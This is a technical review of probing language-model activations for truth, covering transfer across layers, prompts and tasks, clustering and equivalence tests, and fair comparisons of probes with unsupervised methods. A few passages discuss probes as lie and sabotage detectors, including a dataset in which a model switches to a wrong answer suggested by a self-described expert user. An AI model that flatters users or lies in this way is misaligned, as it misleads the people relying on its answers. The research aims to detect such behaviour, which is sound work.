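In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for city facts were almost perfect from early or middle layers onwards. Probes for arithmetic and for the longer counting tasks reached their best scores in much later layers. Probes for counting over two cities followed the same pattern as those for city facts, probably because the model can treat "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" as two facts joined by "and".

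A probe trained on plain city statements was nearly perfect on other plain ones from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked almost every true statement below the false ones. In the middle layers, it classified negated statements well too. Testing only on plain statements would have made layers 4 and 16 look equally good.

The lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ explain the change. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 10%. If the two directions are at right angles, the formula gives a cosine of −0.58 between the probes for plain and negated statements, so the probes point in largely opposite directions. At layer 12, each direction accounted for about 33%, which gives a cosine of 0. By layer 16, $t_G$ accounted for more of the variance than $t_P$.

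Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 for LLaMA3-8B because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to the spread within each class. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property. Their conclusion is consistent with the formula, but it means that the balance between the two directions depends heavily on the layer.

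### Asking whether the statement is correct

Adding a question about correctness to the prompt also changes the direction. Poulis and colleagues compared the bare statement with a prompt that first asks "Is the following correct?" and ends with "Answer:". For city facts, the probe directions trained on the two versions were almost at right angles. Probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy on the question version at certain layers, and did consistently worse on the counting tasks. But prompts that asked about correctness in different words gave very similar directions.

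In control experiments, replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. Removing the word "Answer" but keeping the question brought the direction back close to that of the bare statement. A meaningless opening sentence followed by "Answer:" also moved the direction, though less than a real question did.

One explanation is that a probe at the end of the question version can partly detect the "yes" or "no" the model is about to produce. Marks and Tegmark's copying experiment had shown that the end of the statement and the end of the prompt influence the output separately. A shared answer word could also explain why the question improved transfer between tasks. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to city facts without a question but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with one. The meaningless sentence did not have this effect. In the Gemma models, the question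 mainly helped transfer from counting to city facts instead.

### Harder versions of the same task

One might expect a probe to transfer more easily to a harder version of its own task than to a new subject. Poulis and colleagues found the reverse in some cases. These results are from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, with bare statements:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | City facts (average) | 0.96 |
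| Counting two cities | Counting five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting five cities | Counting five cities | 0.82 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | Below 0.65 |

The probe trained on two-city counting barely beat chance on five-city lists, but a probe trained on five-city counting scored 0.82, so the activations contained a good deal of information about truth that the first probe missed. Checking whether both cities match solves the two-city task but doesn't help with most five-city lists. When probes were trained and tested on the same task, accuracy fell once lists had three cities and hardly changed at four or five, which supports the idea that counting is the difficulty. The same limit appeared in all four models.

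The arithmetic result is less clear. Even a probe trained on three-step arithmetic had an AUROC of only 0.59 with one of the prompts, so the representations may have contained little that any linear probe could detect. Harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect of length.

Their plots also show that a picture can mislead. They plotted each activation's position along the probe's direction and along the direction of greatest remaining variation. For five-city counting, true and false statements looked thoroughly mixed, even though the AUROC was 0.82. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.82 means that the best threshold classifies 74% of the points correctly and leaves 26% on the wrong side. The activations also spread about six times as far along the other axis, which accounts for 42.6% of the variance, compared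 with 1.1% for the probe's direction. K-means would almost certainly split them along that axis.

### One truth direction or several?

Some researchers conclude from transfer tests that models have one general truth direction, while others conclude that each task has its own. They disagree partly because they study different things.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, find that more capable models have more consistent truth directions. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and counted the topics on which the probes worked for negated statements:

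| Model, with or without instruction tuning | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 (6 of 6 when tuned) |

"Successful" here means only an AUROC above 0.5, a low bar. Bao and colleagues also used a single layer per model. For the untuned Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found $t_G$ and $t_P$ about equal in the tuned version. A deeper layer might have given six out of six. The trend with capability may still be real, but we can't separate it from the effect of layer choice using this table.

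Their other results suggest that the direction is fairly general. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", on multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects, and on trivia. Llama-3.1-8B's sampled trivia answers were right 55% of the time overall, 64% of the time when a probe accepted them, and only about 20% when it rejected them. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones, probes for statements about animals scored between 0.50 and 0.58 instead of 1.0, so simple word patterns can't explain the original score.

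Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained probes to classify whether a model's own answer was right, using seven sets of questions on general knowledge, biology, reading and maths. Probes transferred between similar sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between other sets. When they trained on six sets and tested on the seventh, the probes classified 34% of wrong answers as right on average, and far more on some sets. More complex probes did no better.

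Their plots show why clustering would struggle too. The activations formed separate groups for most tasks, and the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. K-means on the combined data would probably group the questions by subject.

But detecting whether a model's answer is right is different from detecting whether a given statement is true. When a model gives a wrong answer, it may lack the right one, and then its activations can't mark the answer as false. A probe has to rely instead on signs of uncertainty or difficulty, which could easily differ between a biology question and an arithmetic problem. The failures are therefore weaker evidence against a general truth direction for plain statements.

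### Near right angles

Researchers often support the claim of separate directions by measuring the angles between them. Most pairs of probes in Azizian and colleagues' main experiment had a cosine below 0.5. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions for correct answers on science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models, and found no cosine above 0.31.

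Small cosines between probes are weak evidence that the probes differ because, as Burns said of Roger's 20 CCS probes, probes at right angles may still sort the statements in nearly the same way. For example, probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of only 0.1. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the other two, the correlation between the two probes' scores is 0.999.

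Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a measure that takes this into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it seems, because a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of an accurate probe will usually be accurate too. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer separate truth directions from the angles between probes alone.

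### What training on everything shows

Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others but failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each, including the lies. The researchers conclude that general directions exist alongside specific ones, and that failed transfer may only mean that a probe trained on one dataset didn't find the general direction.

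Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, also think a universal boundary may exist. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

Ying and colleagues are right that failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction, but success on every training dataset doesn't prove that there is one either. Suppose seven tasks each have their own truth direction, at right angles to the others, with the true and false means each 5 noise standard deviations from their midpoint. A probe that adds up the seven directions would classify 97% of statements correctly on every task, although the tasks share no truth direction. On an eighth task whose direction is at right angles to those seven, it would do no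 better than chance.

Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that the sum of their seven separate probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all the data, and that both did nearly as well as the separate probes. Transfer to a kind of statement left out of training is therefore better evidence of a common direction than a high score on a mixture. By that standard, the evidence is good for simple statements on different topics and for the five kinds of truth in Ying and colleagues' data, but poor for the correctness of a model's own answers across unrelated tasks.

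The lying datasets are also a problem because their labels don't simply mark factual truth. In one, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies. A probe that still tracked factual truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0. The actual AUROC of about 0.55 suggests that the pretence disrupted even how well the probe tracked factual truth.

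In the other dataset, a user who claims relevant expertise suggests an answer, and the model switches to it. Ying and colleagues count this as a lie because the model had answered differently before. But the model's activations could also reflect that it really changed its answer because the user seemed to be an expert. Chat training appears to matter, since probes for definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on this dataset in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models before chat training, but 0.59 and 0.62, respectively, afterwards.

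### Typos, translation and word order

A probe can fail a transfer test because it learned the wrong feature or because the model no longer separates the new true statements from the false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering the words to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating them into French and Spanish, or negating them. They isolated the second cause by both training and testing new probes on the changed statements.

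On the original simple statements, probes for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Typos, punctuation and unusual word order lowered it, and the drop was larger when the model assigned the new text a lower probability. Translation lowered it more than the small change in probability would suggest. The pattern held across four datasets and ten models, though the size of the drop varied a lot. AUROC fell fastest for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so although larger models transfer better to negated statements, that advantage doesn't seem to extend to altered text.

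Negation did not hurt the performance of Haller and colleagues' non-linear probe when they retrained it. This supports the view that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed because of what they had learned, not because the activations lacked information.

The other declines are harder to interpret. A typo in a city's name can remove the information that identifies the city, and machine translation can introduce mistakes. Haller and colleagues always used the last token, which may hold less information about the whole statement when the word order is strange. But on the simple statements, the model's own true-or-false answers declined even more steeply. This suggests that at least part of the loss comes from how the model handles the text rather than from the probes.

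### False, or only improbable?

Transfer tests depend on what sets the false statements apart. In most simple datasets, the false statements are also improbable pieces of text. Marks and Tegmark measured how closely truth matches the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives to each statement:

| Statements | Correlation between truth and text probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
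| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 |

A method that detects only improbable text would do well on the first two datasets and transfer between them, so it would look like a general truth detector. It would mostly be wrong on the negated datasets, because "France" is a likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the statement false.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether probes rely only on how probable the text is. They trained probes on text that makes no factual claim and ends in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These probes were accurate on translations but worse than guessing on some datasets where true statements were improbable. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better overall, so they must have used more than the probability of the text.

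Testers can reduce the problem by choosing false statements that are about as plausible as the true ones. Poulis and colleagues, for example, made their wrong sums differ from the right answer by at most 10. A model's own mistakes are plausible almost by definition, since the model generated them, but using them brings back the problem that the model may not have the right answer. Testers can avoid both problems by using plausible false statements about facts that the model gets right when asked.

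### Neither true nor false

Many sentences don't belong in either the true or the false class. They may express an opinion, describe an invented place, or be true only at certain times. For example, TruthfulQA includes a question about where people work longer hours than in Mexico, and the right answer can differ from year to year. Ying and colleagues count "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although it is true only in the novel. Poulis and colleagues note that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad challenged the two-class setup in 2025 and proposed classifiers with more than two classes.

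For example, suppose true statements lie at 1 on some axis, false ones at −1 and unsettled ones at 0, in equal numbers and with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. K-means with two clusters cuts the axis at 0 and groups half of the unsettled statements with the true ones. A probe trained only on the true and false statements does the same. Both methods would have almost perfect accuracy on a test set without unsettled statements, so that test would not reveal the problem.

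If the tester instead labels the unsettled statements "not true" and trains the probe on all three groups, the best boundary moves to about 0.5. The probe then rejects 5% of the true statements, up from 0.04%. This change comes from the tester's decision about how to label unsettled statements, since the activations are the same. Three clusters or a three-class probe would avoid that decision in this example, but real unsettled statements may not form one group. A claim about Frodo and a claim about an invented city could have quite different activations.

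## When does the evidence show that the distinction is absent?

No experiment can show that a language model's activations contain no information about truth, because a decoder with unlimited computing power could almost always extract some. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard text-generating models, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They made billions of comparisons across six models and found no exceptions. They also reconstruct the exact prompt from one layer's activations. Their algorithm tries possible first tokens until one gives the matching vector, then repeats this for each later token. It needs the vectors at every position, but the proof implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt.

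With enough computing power, someone could recover "The city of Paris is in France" from a single activation vector and check it in an atlas, even if the model had never learned any geography. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that activations can't contain more information about truth than the sentence does, and they almost never contain less. Neither fact shows whether the model has worked out which statements are true.

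"Absent" therefore only makes sense relative to a particular way of reading the activations. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. They choose a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and measure how much the activations $X$ help the best of them to predict the labels $Y$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

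Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the shortest average code length for a label that any predictor in the set achieves with the activations, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the shortest without them. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages that contain an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Decryption adds no information in the usual sense, but it makes the information usable, and a model's layers can do the same for information about whether a statement is true.

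Whether the distinction appears absent can depend entirely on the set of predictors. Suppose true statements about cities and true statements about animals occupy opposite corners of a square, and false ones occupy the other two corners, like the coloured shapes in the earlier example. The usable information is then 0 bits for logistic regression and nearly 1 bit, the maximum, for a probe that can draw curved boundaries.

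A claim that the distinction is absent should name the type of probe, the layer, the token and the kind of statement tested. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a failed linear probe as showing only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen extraction point. Even that conclusion can be too strong, because a good linear boundary may exist but the probe had too little data to find it.

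### Finding out why a clustering failed

When k-means fails to separate true from false statements, the tester can use the truth labels to find out why. This doesn't inflate any score, since the labels are used only to diagnose the failure.

The quickest check is to compute the k-means objective $J$, the total squared distance to the cluster centres, for both the true labelling and the split that k-means found. If the true labelling has the lower $J$, the search failed, and more random starts may help. If the found split has the lower $J$, more starts won't help.

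Absalom Bautista, Hrga and colleagues (2023), in *Ground truth clustering is not the optimum clustering*, ruled out search failures altogether by using an exact solver on 24 small datasets. The table shows four of them, with the share of the total variance that each split accounts for, calculated from their figures:

| Dataset | $J$, true classes | $J$, best split | Variance, true classes | Variance, best split | AMI |
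|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar echoes, 2 classes | 352 | 281 | 3% | 22% | 0.01 |
| Surgery patients, 2 classes | 53,123 | 30,507 | 3% | 44% | 0.00 |
| Iris flowers, 3 classes | 89 | 79 | 87% | 88% | 0.76 |
| Two artificial clusters | 1 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 1.00 |

On the sonar data, even a perfect search would find a split unrelated to the classes. The exact solver is only practical for small datasets, but a tester rarely needs it, because any split with a lower $J$ than the true labelling proves that the true labelling isn't the optimum.

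The next step is to start k-means from the average true activation and the average false one, and see whether it moves away from the truth split. In the earlier example with four clumps, it stays near the truth split even though the topic split has a much lower $J$. True and false statements form separate groups there, but topic is more prominent. On the evenly filled strip, k-means moves away from the truth split immediately. With 100 true and 100 false points, the two averages typically differ enough by chance in their position along the strip that the first step sorts almost 90% of the points by that position alone.

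This check can mislead when there are fewer statements than dimensions, because each point's noise contributes to its own group's average. Most points may then stay in their labelled group after the first clustering step, even if the data are pure noise and the labels are random. The tester can avoid this by computing the averages from half of the statements and clustering the other half.

If the optimal clustering doesn't separate true from false statements, the tester can raise the number of clusters to look for the split beneath more prominent features. Iyer and colleagues found that k-means needed only 2 to 4 clusters to come within 5% of its best agreement with four classes of sentiment, but 13 to 17 for the 28 emotion labels. If the truth split likewise appeared only with more clusters, that would suggest that the distinction exists at a finer level. The tester can also subtract known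 features, such as topic, and cluster again.

Finally, the tester can add data. In the example with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 statements, some splits of the noise have a lower $J$ than the true labelling, so the shortage of examples makes it look as if another feature is more prominent. If agreement with the labels improves as the dataset grows, the earlier failure wasn't evidence that the distinction is absent.

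### Testing whether there are any clusters

Several statistical tests check whether a dataset has any clusters. The dip test, from 1985, applies to a single list of numbers. The dip is the largest difference between their cumulative distribution and that of the closest distribution with a single peak. As *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains, the dip of a distribution is zero if it has one peak and positive if it has more.

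*An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (Ackerman, Adolfsson and Brownstein, 2016) applies the dip test to data with many dimensions by running it on the distances between all pairs of points. Two tight clusters that are far apart produce many short distances and many long ones, so the distribution of distances has two peaks. In simulations with up to 10 dimensions, the test detected bell-shaped clusters at least 97.9% of the time and raised no false alarms on a single bell-shaped cloud. But *An Aposteriorical Clusterability Criterion for k-Means++ and Simplicity of Clustering* (2017) reports that the distances can have several peaks even when the data have no structure.

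The method can also miss real clusters in thousands of dimensions. In the 4,096-dimensional example, distances within and between classes are so similar that they form a single peak, even though someone who knew the right direction could classify most statements correctly.

A tester could instead apply the dip test to the scores of held-out statements along a trained probe's direction. This checks specifically for a gap between true and false statements, but a distinction can exist without a gap. Two bell curves of equal size and width merge into a single peak when their means are no more than two standard deviations apart, and at two standard deviations a probe can still be 84% accurate. The statements have to be held out because fitting a direction to a small dataset can itself create a gap in that dataset's scores.

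SigClust, introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2008, tests whether k-means with two clusters does better than it would on a single bell-shaped cloud. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) and *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) describe the procedure:

1. Split the data with k-means and compute the share of the variance that remains within the clusters.
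2. Fit a single bell-shaped cloud to the data and draw many artificial datasets from it.
3. Split each artificial dataset in the same way.
4. Check whether the real share is unusually low compared with the artificial ones.

*Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) notes that SigClust was designed for data with many dimensions and few samples, which suits activations. But a significant result only shows that the data don't follow a single bell-shaped distribution. On the evenly filled strip, k-means leaves 26% of the variance within its clusters, compared with about 37% for a bell-shaped cloud of the same length and height, so with a few hundred points SigClust would report significant clustering even though the strip has no gap. SigClust can also miss small groups, which matters if false statements are rare. The 2023 paper shows a case where it fails to confirm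 a split between a few outliers and the rest of the data.

These tests don't use truth labels, except when a tester applies the dip test along a trained probe's direction. A positive result could therefore come from topic, sentence length or anything else that forms groups. A negative result means only that the test found no groups. A probe may still separate the statements perfectly, as it does on the strip.

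### What to check when a probe fails

A failed probe is stronger evidence than a failed clustering because the probe is trained directly to predict truth. But it is weak evidence if the model can't answer the questions. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) checked whether models could do the task before probing them, though the probes tested whether a model represents the paths it doesn't choose, not truth. The task was to pick the better of two routes through a small map described in text. Qwen3-4B answered only 9 of 16 of the simplest problems correctly, so Sion didn't probe it. Gemma-4-31B got 60 out of 60.

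The probe must also pass a positive control, a test of whether it can find something known to be there. Sion tested whether a probe could tell which of two continuations of the unchosen route led to a reward, and it scored 47.9%, close to chance. As a control, the probe also had to identify the first stop on the chosen route from twelve candidates. It was right 39.9% of the time, below the 80% Sion had required in advance, so the main result was inconclusive.

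Sion then added training data and switched from layer 56 to layer 40, choosing the layer by its score on the control. The control rose to 88.6%, but accuracy on the unchosen route was still 52.1%, with a 95% interval of 48.0% to 55.7%. This is better evidence of absence than the first attempt provided, but it is still limited. When the prompt listed the rules in a different order, which gave the probe more information about the candidates, accuracy was 70.3%. Sion recorded the result as "not detected" and didn't claim that the model lacked the representation.

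A probe that passes an easy control may still miss a weak signal. To measure how sensitive a truth probe is, a tester could plant a signal of known size by adding the same short vector to the activations of a random half of the statements, then train the usual probe to tell the two halves apart. Repeating this with shorter and shorter vectors shows the smallest difference the probe can detect. A signal is harder to find in directions where the activations already vary a lot, so it makes sense to try several directions. Because the planted signal is linear, this test can't show that the probe would detect a more complicated pattern.

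The tester should also plot accuracy against the number of training examples. Take the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, but let the squared length of $m$, the vector from the overall mean to the average true statement, be 0.25. The formula for the labelled difference of means then gives this learning curve:

| Labelled training examples | Accuracy on new statements |
|---|---|
| 100 | 52% |
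| 1,000 | 55% |
| 4,000 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 62% |
| 40,000 | 66% |
| Unlimited | 69% |

A tester with 100 examples would probably conclude that the probe had failed, although the activations allow 69% accuracy. If accuracy is still rising as examples are added, that is a sign of too little data. Accuracy that stays at 50% is stronger evidence that the distinction is absent, but only up to the number of examples tried, because the difference between 50% and 52% is hard to measure.

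The remaining checks are to try other layers, other tokens and non-linear probes. Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer for arithmetic was much later than for city facts, so testing only the layer chosen for one task can miss the distinction in another. Non-linear probes can detect the opposite-corner layout, but they usually need more data. Plots can't replace these checks, since the true and false five-city counting statements looked thoroughly mixed in a plot even though a probe could partly separate them.

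A probe may also fail only in that it doesn't beat a simple baseline. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), probes on the activations of a 4-billion-parameter model predicted whether its written conclusions were correct with an AUROC of 0.818. A baseline that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, scored 0.947. The paper concludes that this doesn't show the activations lack information about correctness, because the models it tested tended to fail by writing fragments, which were already evident from the text.

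### How many test statements does it take?

Suppose a probe gets 52% of 400 held-out statements right. The 95% interval is

$$0.52 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{400}}$$

or about 47% to 57%. The result is compatible with guessing, but also with a weak but real ability to tell true from false. Narrowing the margin to two points either way takes about 2,400 statements, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number.

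A test on 400 statements also has little power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. If the probe's true accuracy is 55%, the result will differ significantly from chance only about half the time. If it is 52%, this will happen about 13% of the time. Sion faced this problem after the 52.1% result and decided not to run a new test with about 600 groups of related problems, because its power would have been only about 0.35 if the true advantage was two points.

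These figures assume that the statements are independent. If the 400 statements form 200 pairs, and the probe always gets both statements in a pair right or both wrong, the margin of error is about 7 points instead of 5, the same as for 200 independent statements. Sion allowed for this by treating each group of related problems as a unit.

A small enough test set will make almost any probe statistically indistinguishable from chance, so failing to find a significant difference isn't evidence that there is none. Equivalence testing requires the tester to show that any difference is small. The tester first chooses a margin, such as 5 percentage points, within which a difference from chance would be too small to matter. If chance is 50%, the usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against accuracy of 55% or more and one against accuracy of 45% or less. The lower limit matters because a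 probe that is reliably wrong also contains information about truth. If each test uses a 5% significance level, the probe passes both when the 90% confidence interval for its accuracy lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

| Test statements | Accuracy | 90% interval | Above chance? | Within 5 points of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 52% | 47.9–56.1% | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1,600 | 52% | 49.9–54.1% | Not shown | Yes |
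| 10,000 | 52% | 51.2–52.8% | Yes | Yes |

With 400 statements, the result supports neither the conclusion that the probe beats guessing nor the conclusion that its advantage is too small to matter under the chosen margin. With 10,000, it supports both. The tester should choose the number of statements in advance, because a probe that only guesses would pass the test for absence about 28% of the time with 400 statements and about 98% of the time with 1,600.

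Some researchers set a margin for success instead. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if it is significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least 5%. This prevents tiny differences from counting as discoveries. But failing to meet this standard doesn't show that a probe is equivalent to those trained on shuffled labels, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

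Passing an equivalence test doesn't show that the activations of true and false statements are nearly the same. In the learning curve above, a probe trained on 1,000 examples reaches 55% accuracy where an ideal linear probe would reach 69%. The equivalence test puts an upper bound only on the accuracy of the probe being tested. The planted signal and the learning curve indicate how much more a better probe might find.

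### Wrong answers that look like right ones

The strongest published case for something like absence concerns a model's own mistakes. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether its answer is true. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for 12,293 facts about people, such as parents, spouse or date of birth.

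They then divided the wrong answers into two groups by blocking the model's attention to the person's name and measuring how much its predictions changed. If the predictions changed by more than the average for correct answers, they classified the wrong answer as based on learned associations. An example would be naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two often appear together in text. The other wrong answers depended less on the name and were closer to generic guesses.

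Cheang and colleagues compared each group with the correct answers, using the last token's activations. They trained the probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each:

| Wrong answers | Silhouette, Llama | Silhouette, Mistral | Probe AUROC, Llama | Probe AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on learned associations | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Other | 0.397 | 0.327 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

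The silhouettes show that the association-based errors don't cluster separately from the correct answers, while the other errors do. A silhouette near zero is weak evidence of absence, since the true and false halves of the strip also have a silhouette near zero. The probes are more informative. For Llama, the 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.69 runs from 0.66 to 0.72, so the difference between correct answers and association-based errors is small but present, even for these probes. If the scores follow bell curves, the best threshold would classify about 64% of answers correctly.

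The probes used only the last layer, and Cheang and colleagues don't report a learning curve, so a different probe might do better. But they also fine-tuned the models, and fine-tuning can draw on every layer. After training to refuse questions that had led to association-based errors, Llama refused only 33% of new questions of this kind. After similar training on questions that had led to the other errors, it refused 82% of new ones. The choice of probe is therefore less likely to explain the whole result, although the fine-tuning was brief and also used only 1,000 wrong answers.

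Probes may score high on the other errors mostly because they detect how familiar a person is, rather than whether an answer is true. For Llama, the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page alone separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87. The same measure scored 0.48 for association-based errors.

The researchers selected the association-based errors for relying heavily on the person's name, but didn't select the correct answers in the same way. A probe could therefore get part of its 0.69 by detecting stronger reliance on the name. Matching the groups on this reliance would give a cleaner test, and the score might fall further.

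In these two models, probes of this kind find only a weak difference between correct answers and association-based errors, which supports the absence of the distinction in a narrow sense. The results don't show that the models fail to distinguish true statements from false ones when someone else supplies the statements, since a model that answers wrongly may never have learned the right answer. Researchers could test this by showing the model the right name next to the wrong one it gave. If it chose the right name no more often than chance, there was probably nothing for the probe to find. If it usually chose correctly, it had the information, and the probe failed because that information wasn't accessible at the point where the model answered.

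## How should a fair comparison be set up and read?

A fair comparison starts with the claim to be tested, because "the model represents truth" can mean different things. It may mean that truth is readable, so that someone with labels can train a probe to classify new statements correctly. Testing this requires a probe, held-out statements and a baseline, such as the score from wording alone. It doesn't require clustering, so a failed clustering is not evidence against the claim.

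A stronger claim is that truth is the main division in the activations. Testing this requires clustering unpaired activations, because pairing removes many of the other features that could divide them. The clusters should match truth better than they match topic, sentence length or any other property the tester can label. A probe can't confirm this claim, but if the probe does well and the clustering doesn't, something other than truth is probably more prominent.

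If a method can find truth without labels, a user who doesn't know the answers should be able to use it. A test of this claim can therefore fairly use pairs that such a user could write. But the tester also has to make every other choice without labels and compare the result with the user's alternatives, such as asking the model directly.

Garg recommends stating the comparison before looking at any probe scores, and suggests reporting several floors when no single one is obviously right. Each floor would use more of the input than the one before. For true and false statements, a tester might start with the last word alone, then use all the words, then add pairs of adjacent words.

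### Is the probe a rival or a ceiling?

Burns and colleagues treated logistic regression as a ceiling because it used labels, and Canavan and colleagues treated their supervised probe the same way. This makes sense if the intended user has no labels for the task. The probe's score then estimates how much a method without labels could have recovered.

A supervised probe is a competing option if the user could train it. Someone with 50 labelled statements can either train a probe on them or use them to decide which cluster contains the true statements, and needs to know which use works better. A user with no labels for hard questions may still have some for easy ones. Mallen and colleagues tested this case with their Alice and Bob models, and supervised probes trained on the easy questions did better than CCS on the hard ones.

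Since CCS needs no labels, it could also train on all the questions, including the hard ones with Bob. This should have helped, but its score fell from 0.54 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is the ceiling. The top principal component's score fell from 0.54 to 0.36. The researchers had even used the correct answers to choose the orientation in both cases.

A ceiling can also be too low if the probe that sets it was trained on too few labels. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained to detect falsehoods and tested on detecting sabotage were still improving at about 153,000 training examples, the largest number tried. A probe trained on a few hundred statements may therefore fall well short of what more labels would allow, and so may an unlabelled method that matches it.

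### Separating labels from preparation

A crossed design keeps the effect of labels apart from the effect of pairing by trying every combination:

| Labels for fitting | Raw activations | Topic means subtracted | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | K-means | K-means | K-means |
| All | Logistic regression | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |

The difference between the two rows shows what labels add for a given preparation, and the differences along a row show what each preparation adds for a given method.

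The test has to be the same in all six cells. Choosing the true statement from a pair is easier than judging one statement alone, so pairing would look too good if only the paired methods were choosing from pairs. The tester can avoid this by reducing every fitted method to a direction $w$. For logistic regression these are the weights, and for k-means it is the line from one centre to the other. Each method then chooses statement $a$ over its opposite $b$ if

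$$w \cdot (x_a - x_b) > 0$$

Topic means cancel out of this difference, so the tester doesn't need to know them for new topics. The preparation now affects only which direction a method learns. To support a claim about judging single statements, the tester needs a separate test with a threshold for each method.

Mallen and colleagues seem to come closest to this design. They trained supervised probes on both unpaired and paired activations but ran the unsupervised methods only on pairs, so their results can't show how much pairing helped those methods.

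Two methods that use pairs may still get different inputs. Farquhar and colleagues gave k-means the differences within pairs and logistic regression both activations joined end to end, so part of the gap they found between the two methods on T5-11B could come from the input rather than the labels.

### What to hold equal

All the methods should use the same statements, the same token, the same scaling and the same test set. The best layer for a probe isn't always the best for clustering, so it is fairer to choose each method's layer by the same rule than to use one layer for all of them. Mallen and colleagues take the earliest layer whose AUROC is at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90, they use the first layer that reaches 0.88. This rule needs labelled validation data, so those labels count towards the number each method has used.

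The methods should also get similar effort. Trying ten settings for the probe and one for k-means favours the probe. Uneven effort does less harm if it favours the method that loses. For example, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports CCS's accuracy at its best layer and in its better orientation, both chosen with labels. The paper's own method still beat CCS by 77% to 67% on maths problems and by 91% to 63% on TruthfulQA. If CCS had won, its use of labels would have made the result hard to interpret.

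Reusing a layer chosen on the original statements can introduce a subtler bias. Haller and colleagues tried up to six layers on those statements and used the best one for the versions with typos and other changes. So only the score on the original statements was picked as the highest of several. This could exaggerate the drop in score on the altered versions, though probably not by much with so few layers.

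### Accuracy against labels used

Labels can be used to decide which cluster contains the true statements, to choose a layer or other setting, or to fit a probe's weights. A label-budget curve plots held-out accuracy against the total number of labels used for all these purposes. The tester runs every method with 0, 1, 8, 50 and all of the labels, and decides in advance how each method will use them.

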